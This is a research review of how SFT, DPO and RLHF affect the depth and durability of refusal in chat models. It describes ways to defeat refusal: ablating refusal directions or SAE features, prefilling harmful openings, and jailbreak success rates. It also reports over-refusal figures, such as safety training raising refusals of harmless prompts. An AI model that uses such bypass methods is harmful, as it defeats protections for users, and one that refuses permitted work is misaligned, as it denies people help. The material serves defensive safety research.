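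Refusal behaviour can vary noticeably between seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five runs of a small Llama model on the same harmless instruction data had harmfulness scores between 0.73 and 0.82. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports less variation, with standard deviations in attack success of 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points over three seeds for Mistral and Llama models.

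Over-refusal seems to vary more between seeds than refusal of harmful requests does. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds of several refusal-training recipes for Qwen3 8B. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe answers to harmful requests and 8.0 points for over-refusal on XSTest's harmless prompts. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the over-refusal rate on these prompts was 8.4 points lower for the ORPO version of Llama than for the reasoning SFT version. There was only one run of each version, so a gap of that size could be due to the seed.

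### Different directions, similar refusals

Refusal can also look noisy because it takes several forms. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of prompt that a model might decline, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions with missing information and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Directions from repeated samples of the same category had similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99. Some categories had fewer than 50 suitable prompts, so samples of 32 must have shared many of them, which inflates the agreement. Even so, sampling noise can't explain such large differences between categories.

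Steering Gemma with any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often it refused. In the main results, each direction made it refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. Steering this strong would hide most differences, but the results at lower strengths also support the claim. With the direction for questions about the model as a person, at strength 60, Gemma refused 100% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. With the direction for help with crimes, the rates were almost the same, 98% and 66%, at strength 30. The directions seem to differ in how much strength they need, but not much in the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones.

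(The lower-strength results have one oddity. By design, Gemma should refuse half of the harmless test prompts without steering, yet it refused only 20% to 29% of them with the weakest steering.)

The style of refusal changed more. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction for questions about the model as a person, all of its refusals cited its limitations as an AI, whereas with the general safety direction they all cited safety or ethics. The contrast was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where safety refusals were the most common type with both directions, at 48% and 80%.

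The ablation results are harder to interpret. Removing any one of the 11 directions from Gemma stopped at most 14% of its refusals across all categories, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of categories stopped 81%. Joad and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared core. But if 11 directions have cosines of 0.5 with each other, their average has a cosine of about 0.74 with each one, so it is surprising that the mixed direction worked so much better. They also used different harmless prompts to compute the mixed direction, which may explain part of the gap. They write that removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the figure for Gemma in their results table is only 1.8% across all categories.

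Another of their results suggests that the usual refusal direction mostly tracks harm. They computed a direction by comparing harmless prompts that Gemma wrongly refused with those it answered. Its average cosine with the usual direction was only about 0.10. If both directions mainly represented the decision to refuse, they should have been much more alike.

All three models in this study, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, were finished chat models, so the results show that several directions can exist after tuning, but not which stage created them.

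### Features that switch on when others are removed

A model may also keep refusing after an ablation because other features take over. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for such redundancy in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders to find features close to the refusal direction, then searched for small sets of features whose removal made the model answer a harmful request. They found such sets for 33% of 861 harmful prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features worked on five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama.

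Many of the features in these sets were inactive on the prompts for which they mattered, including 1,656 of Gemma's 2,538 and 77 of Llama's 110. Removing an inactive feature should do nothing, but when Prakash and colleagues removed only the active ones, the number of prompts answered fell from about 280 to 103 for Gemma and from about 600 to 372 for Llama. They conclude that removing the active features causes some inactive ones to become active and preserve the refusal.

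Increasing the activity of these backup features made Gemma warn against meditation or refuse to discuss it, which suggests that they can contribute to refusal. In Llama, the same intervention mostly produced broken text. About three-quarters of Llama's backup features became active on special tokens, and nearly all of those did so on the marker that begins every text. The request comes after this marker and can't affect activations there, so features that switch on at the marker must be reacting to the ablation, not detecting harm in the request. They might support a general tendency to refuse, or they might be a side effect of disturbing the model.

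Redundancy of this kind could explain why Tülu 3's SFT model kept 79% of its refusals after Du and colleagues' ablation, though nobody has looked for backup features in that model. Such redundancy also occurs outside SFT and DPO pipelines. Llama 3.1 Instruct was trained with SFT and DPO, but Chen and colleagues describe the chat version of Gemma 2 2B as a product of SFT, RLHF and distillation (training on a larger model's outputs).

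Gemma's much larger number of features doesn't show that RLHF spreads refusal more widely. Prakash and colleagues considered up to 200 features per layer in Gemma but only 10 in Llama, because removing more made Llama's output incoherent. The sparse autoencoders also add noise, since two trained on the same data with different seeds may share only about 30% of their features.

### Model size can look like a pipeline effect

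Model size could produce differences that look like effects of tuning. In an informal test, the best single direction was ablated in each of seven chat models, and another model then scored their answers to 100 harmful requests for compliance. The score was about 90% for Gemma 2B and 80% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 21% for Llama 3.2 1B and 15% for Llama 3.2 3B. Removing four directions at once raised the 1B model's score only to 36%.

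Llama 3.1 8B scored nearly as high as Gemma 2B, so the lower score of Llama 3.2 1B is unlikely to mean that Meta's pipeline spreads refusal over more directions than Google's. Size is a better explanation within the Llama family, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B Llama scored lower than the 1B one, and Qwen3 1.7B had the highest score of all, at about 96%. Llama 3.2 was also released after Llama 3.1, so its training may differ in other ways.

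Seed noise may also depend on model size. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, SFT runs of Llama 3.1 8B were closer together than SFT runs of Qwen3 1.7B, although the two models also needed different autoencoders. Updating all the weights instead of using LoRA roughly tripled the distance between SFT runs on Qwen. This increase was much larger than the difference between SFT and DPO with LoRA, so someone comparing pipelines could easily mistake the effect of such a setting for the effect of the training method.

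### Are SFT and DPO pipelines noisier than RLHF?

A direct test would need several runs of each pipeline from the same base model with the same safety data, including at least one pipeline that uses a reward learned from human preferences. No study has done this, and the indirect evidence gives little support to any version of the claim.

Adding stages doesn't seem to make harmful and harmless requests overlap more. In Labunets' OLMo 2 checkpoints, the spread of activations around the refusal direction hardly changed after SFT. Jain and colleagues' DPO models separated safe from unsafe inputs more widely than their SFT models did.

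Later stages also don't seem to spread refusal over more directions. Ablation stopped more refusals in OLMo 2 after DPO than after SFT alone, and it stopped almost all refusals in Llama 3.1 Instruct, which also had DPO. *GRAFT* reports that DPO uses fewer dimensions than RLHF, but the only model it seems to use for RLHF was probably trained with DPO.

There is reason to doubt that RLHF would have less seed noise. It normally starts from an SFT model, so it inherits the differences SFT left between runs. A shared reward model might reduce those differences by pulling the SFT models towards a common result, but the KL penalty would keep each one near its own starting point.

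## Does the tuning method decide how durable refusal is?

The choice among SFT, DPO and RLHF seems to matter less for the durability of refusal than the situations covered in training. Refusal is durable if it survives jailbreaks, damage to the model's activations and later fine-tuning. In their standard forms, all three methods mostly teach a model how to begin a refusal. With SFT alone, researchers have made refusal much harder to break by changing the training examples or conditions.

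### Shallow alignment

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls alignment shallow when tuning changes a model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a response. Llama 2-Chat 7B began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A base model can already continue a refusal, so tuning only has to make it start one.

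To find out whether tuned models take this shortcut, they paired each instruction $x$ with a harmful answer $y$ and measured the KL divergence between the tuned and base models at each position $k$:

$$D_k = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\big]$$

The tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B diverged from their base models much more at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, a tuned model therefore continues it much as the base model would. When the response already contained the start of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

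In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones. Training included RLHF for Llama 2-Chat and DPO for Llama 3.1 Instruct, so neither method prevents the decline.

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to train Llama 2-Chat on 256 "safety recovery examples", in which a response starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. With $h_{\le k}$ for the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer and $r$ for the refusal, the loss was

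$$-0.2\;\mathbb{E}\log \pi_\theta(r\mid x, h_{\le k}) \;-\; 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

Half the time $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was between 1 and 100. The second term uses harmless instructions $x'$ and the model's earlier answers $y'$ to preserve its other behaviour.

After this training, which was ordinary SFT on unusual examples, the tuned and base models differed much more at later token positions. When a response began with 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The success rate of adversarial suffixes, which the training data didn't include, fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

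Shallow refusals can also be easy to lose in later fine-tuning. After ordinary SFT on dialogue summaries, Llama 2-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, although Gemma's barely changed. Qi and colleagues then used a loss that protects the first five tokens. It multiplies the gradient at position $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

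where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning and a larger $\beta_t$ gives stronger protection. Suppose fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely as before. At the second to fifth positions, where $\beta_t$ is 2, the weight is then only 0.02. Beyond the fifth, where $\beta_t$ is 0.1, it is still 0.89. With this loss, Llama 2-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose only to 3.2%, and its summaries were nearly as good.

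### Why SFT and DPO might concentrate on early tokens

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain shallow alignment by what happens to the gradient during training. They assume that after some position $t_c$, the base model gives the next token of every response in the safety data, whether a harmful answer or a refusal, a probability above $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small. They call this assumption autoregressive consistency.

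A token that the model already expects teaches it little. If the target token has probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to that token's raw score is $1-p$. An unexpected opening such as "I cannot", with $p = 0.05$, gives 0.95, while a predictable later word with $p = 0.99$ gives 0.01. Lyu and colleagues also assume that small changes to the weights can change the raw scores only by a limited amount, set by a constant $C$. For every position after $t_c$, it follows that

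$$\|\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{\le t})\| < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

The gradients of both losses are sums of terms like these. SFT adds up the gradients of $\log \pi_\theta$ over the tokens of the refusal $r$. At the start of training, DPO does the same for the refusal and subtracts the corresponding sum for a harmful answer $h$:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(r_t\mid x,r_{<t}) - \sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(h_t\mid x,h_{<t})\Big]$$

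The later terms are small in both cases, so the first update mainly changes the early tokens. If the learning rate is low enough, later predictions hardly move and the assumption remains nearly true for the next update. The same argument applies to each following update, so after a fixed number of steps the model is still close to its base at late positions.

The measurements don't support such a strong assumption. In the Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound is just $C$, which rules out very little. Responses also have many more late tokens than early ones. Five opening tokens with $p = 0.05$ contribute 4.75 in total by the simple measure above, while 100 later tokens with $p = 0.5$ contribute 50.

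The argument might still hold under a weaker assumption, that the base model predicts the right mixture of continuations even if it can't predict the exact word. Suppose half the refusals in the data continue with "help" and half with "assist", and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. Each example pushes the scores one way or the other, but the pushes cancel on average, so late gradients could be small. Lyu and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, and they present their measurements only as evidence for a softer form of consistency.

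SFT and DPO also differ in a way that the gradient bound doesn't capture. SFT on plain refusals never trains the model on a partly written harmful answer. DPO does if the rejected responses are harmful, but it only makes the next harmful token less likely and gives no example of switching from a harmful answer to a refusal.

### Does the argument extend to RLHF?

The theorem covers only SFT and DPO. For RLHF, Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Let $h_t$ now stand for the expected harm of the finished response, given its first $t$ tokens. For an objective that reduces expected harm subject to a KL penalty, position $t$ contributes

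$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

to the gradient of expected harm. This is zero if the choice of token at that position makes no difference to how harmful the response will be. Young calls the point after which harm is settled the "harm horizon".

Suppose a model refuses 80% of the time, and its first token determines whether it refuses. Harm is 0 for a refusal and 1 for an answer. Expected harm starts at 0.2 and moves to 0 or 1 after the first token. The average squared change is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 at the first token and zero at every later token, so later tokens get no gradient from harm, even if their wording is unpredictable.

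The result is narrower than Young's claim that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, because it applies only when harm is settled early in the responses the model itself generates. If the model sometimes begins a harmful answer and then stops, later tokens affect harm, and RLHF can reward stopping. The theorem means RLHF can't reinforce a recovery the model never attempts. Young reports no experiments. Real reward models also score qualities such as helpfulness, so training can change later tokens for reasons unrelated to harm.

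Because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, training on early tokens changes its predictions for later ones as a side effect. Young shows that these changes are unrelated to harm beyond the horizon. The late divergence of 0.5 in Llama 3.1 is therefore not evidence of deep refusal. A better test would measure how often the model recovers partway through a harmful answer.

RLHF has a further problem once a model refuses reliably, because its samples then contain few harmful openings to penalise. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version of this point. For a prompt $x$ with expected reward $V(x)$,

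$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6L\gamma\, s^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the response length, $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the model's scores are to its weights, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own responses. With a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for answering, $s^{2/3}$ is 0.63 if the model refuses half the time and 0.10 if it refuses 999 times in 1,000. A similar bound holds for PPO, but SFT's gradient need not vanish in the same circumstances. Their experiments didn't involve safety. Still, the result could help explain why reinforcement learning changes refusal little when SFT has already made it nearly universal.

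Bach and colleagues attribute shallow alignment under all three methods to weaker gradients at later tokens, which they say have longer chains of dependencies. This explanation is less convincing for RLHF, because they analyse the loss used in SFT.

### Training a model to keep several refusal directions

A model can also fail because its refusal depends too heavily on one direction. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call such refusal "fail-open" because the model complies when part of the mechanism stops working. They wanted models that keep refusing when this happens, just as safety equipment defaults to a safe state when a component breaks.

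Their training runs for ten rounds. Each round finds a direction on which refusal currently depends, blocks it together with all those found earlier, and uses SFT to teach the model to refuse without them. The data are 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals, mostly from the model itself. A KL penalty on 4,700 harmless prompts normally keeps other answers close to the original. (For Llama 2, they used SFT here too, because the original model already refused too many harmless prompts.)

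The main experiments covered five chat models. The table shows average success across six kinds of jailbreak, refusals of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, and average accuracy on six general tests, before and after training.

| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 28% → 54% | 58.5% → 57.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 2% → 8% | 61.2% → 61.0% |
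| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 2% → 12% | 61.2% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 0% → 24% | 67.5% → 67.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 6% → 4% | 68.4% → 68.0% |

Accuracy hardly changed, but average over-refusal rose from 7.6% to 20.4%. Coalson and Hong's headline figure of 88.5% compliance with harmless prompts is more favorable because it also includes everyday instructions, which the models nearly always answered. The training data contained other XSTest prompts, so over-refusal might be higher on a benchmark absent from the training data. In a later test on Granite 4.1 8B, attack success fell from 46.0% to 1.9% with no increase in over-refusal.

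They checked the ten directions in three of the finished models. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, eight of the ten were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, as were seven in Gemma 2 9B. Fewer strongly affected behaviour. When added one at a time, four to six directions per model brought compliance with harmless prompts below 80%, and only two or three brought it below 10%.

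A direction can also be significant but barely active. In Llama 3, the sixth to tenth directions had almost no activity on harmful prompts, so only about five were substantially active. Yet ablating all ten raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%, compared with 97% in a version trained with just the newest direction blocked each round. Something outside the ten directions must sustain most of these refusals, and Coalson and Hong suggest a nonlinear mechanism. Ablating a newly optimised direction still made Llama 3 answer 17.0% of harmful requests.

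Having several directions doesn't necessarily make refusal deep. When the response already began with a harmful answer, attack success fell from an average of 49.6% to 21.7% across the five models, but stayed above 83% in Llama 3 8B. That model could lose all ten directions and still refuse from the start, but it usually failed to recover after a harmful opening.

Spreading refusal out may also make it harder to correct, which is part of the three-way trade-off proposed in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. Coalson and Hong didn't test whether a small edit could undo the extra over-refusal.

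### Different results from the same method

Experiments that keep the tuning method fixed give the clearest evidence that the method doesn't decide how durable refusal is. Lyu and colleagues used SFT to tune Llama 2-Chat 7B on three versions of the same safety data. They measured how often the model gave a harmful answer when 50 tokens of harmful text appeared at the start of its response or partway through a refusal.

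| SFT examples | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text within a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Refusals after a harmful start | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Refusals after harmful text within a refusal | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Both kinds of recovery example helped against both attacks, but each worked best against the attack it resembled. R2D2's robustness similarly applied mainly to a fixed set of attacks. According to *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), training models to internalise a safe role also made most base models less vulnerable to harmful openings than standard SFT did.

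Training can also move the point at which a model decides whether to refuse. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before deciding. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. The early-token pattern therefore seems to depend on training the model with responses that open with the decision.

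The same kind of change also affects reinforcement learning. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train two reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They started some responses to harmful prompts with unsafe reasoning and some responses to harmless prompts with overcautious reasoning. Each model had to recover from this start to earn a high reward, and training updated it only on the tokens it wrote.

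Compared with ordinary DAPO on the same prompts, safety scores rose by 12.3% on direct harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks, and the models were more helpful on harmless prompts that they might wrongly refuse. Safety also improved by 24% on a test that began with harmful reasoning. These gains fit Young's analysis, since starting from harmful reasoning makes the outcome depend on later tokens.

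Peng and colleagues' models also improved on jailbreaks that began with no injected reasoning, so the benefit extended beyond the situation they were trained on. This counts against *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), which argues, partly from studies of reasoning, that reinforcement learning only makes existing refusal patterns more likely and is therefore unlikely to protect against unfamiliar attacks.

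More training of the same kind may not help. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), extra compute and a different set of harmful prompts did not improve the balance between safety and over-refusal after SFT. The learning rate had more effect on that balance. The benefit of training seems to depend on whether the examples put the model in situations it has to recover from. Safety data in pretraining may also make refusal more durable before any of these methods is applied.

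The method still influences which cases a model sees in training by default. In SFT, people rarely write refusals that begin with a harmful answer, and in reinforcement learning, a model that reliably refuses rarely samples one. But developers can add such cases to either kind of training. It is unknown whether they would then help more in one than the other, because Peng and colleagues' SFT baseline had no recovery examples.
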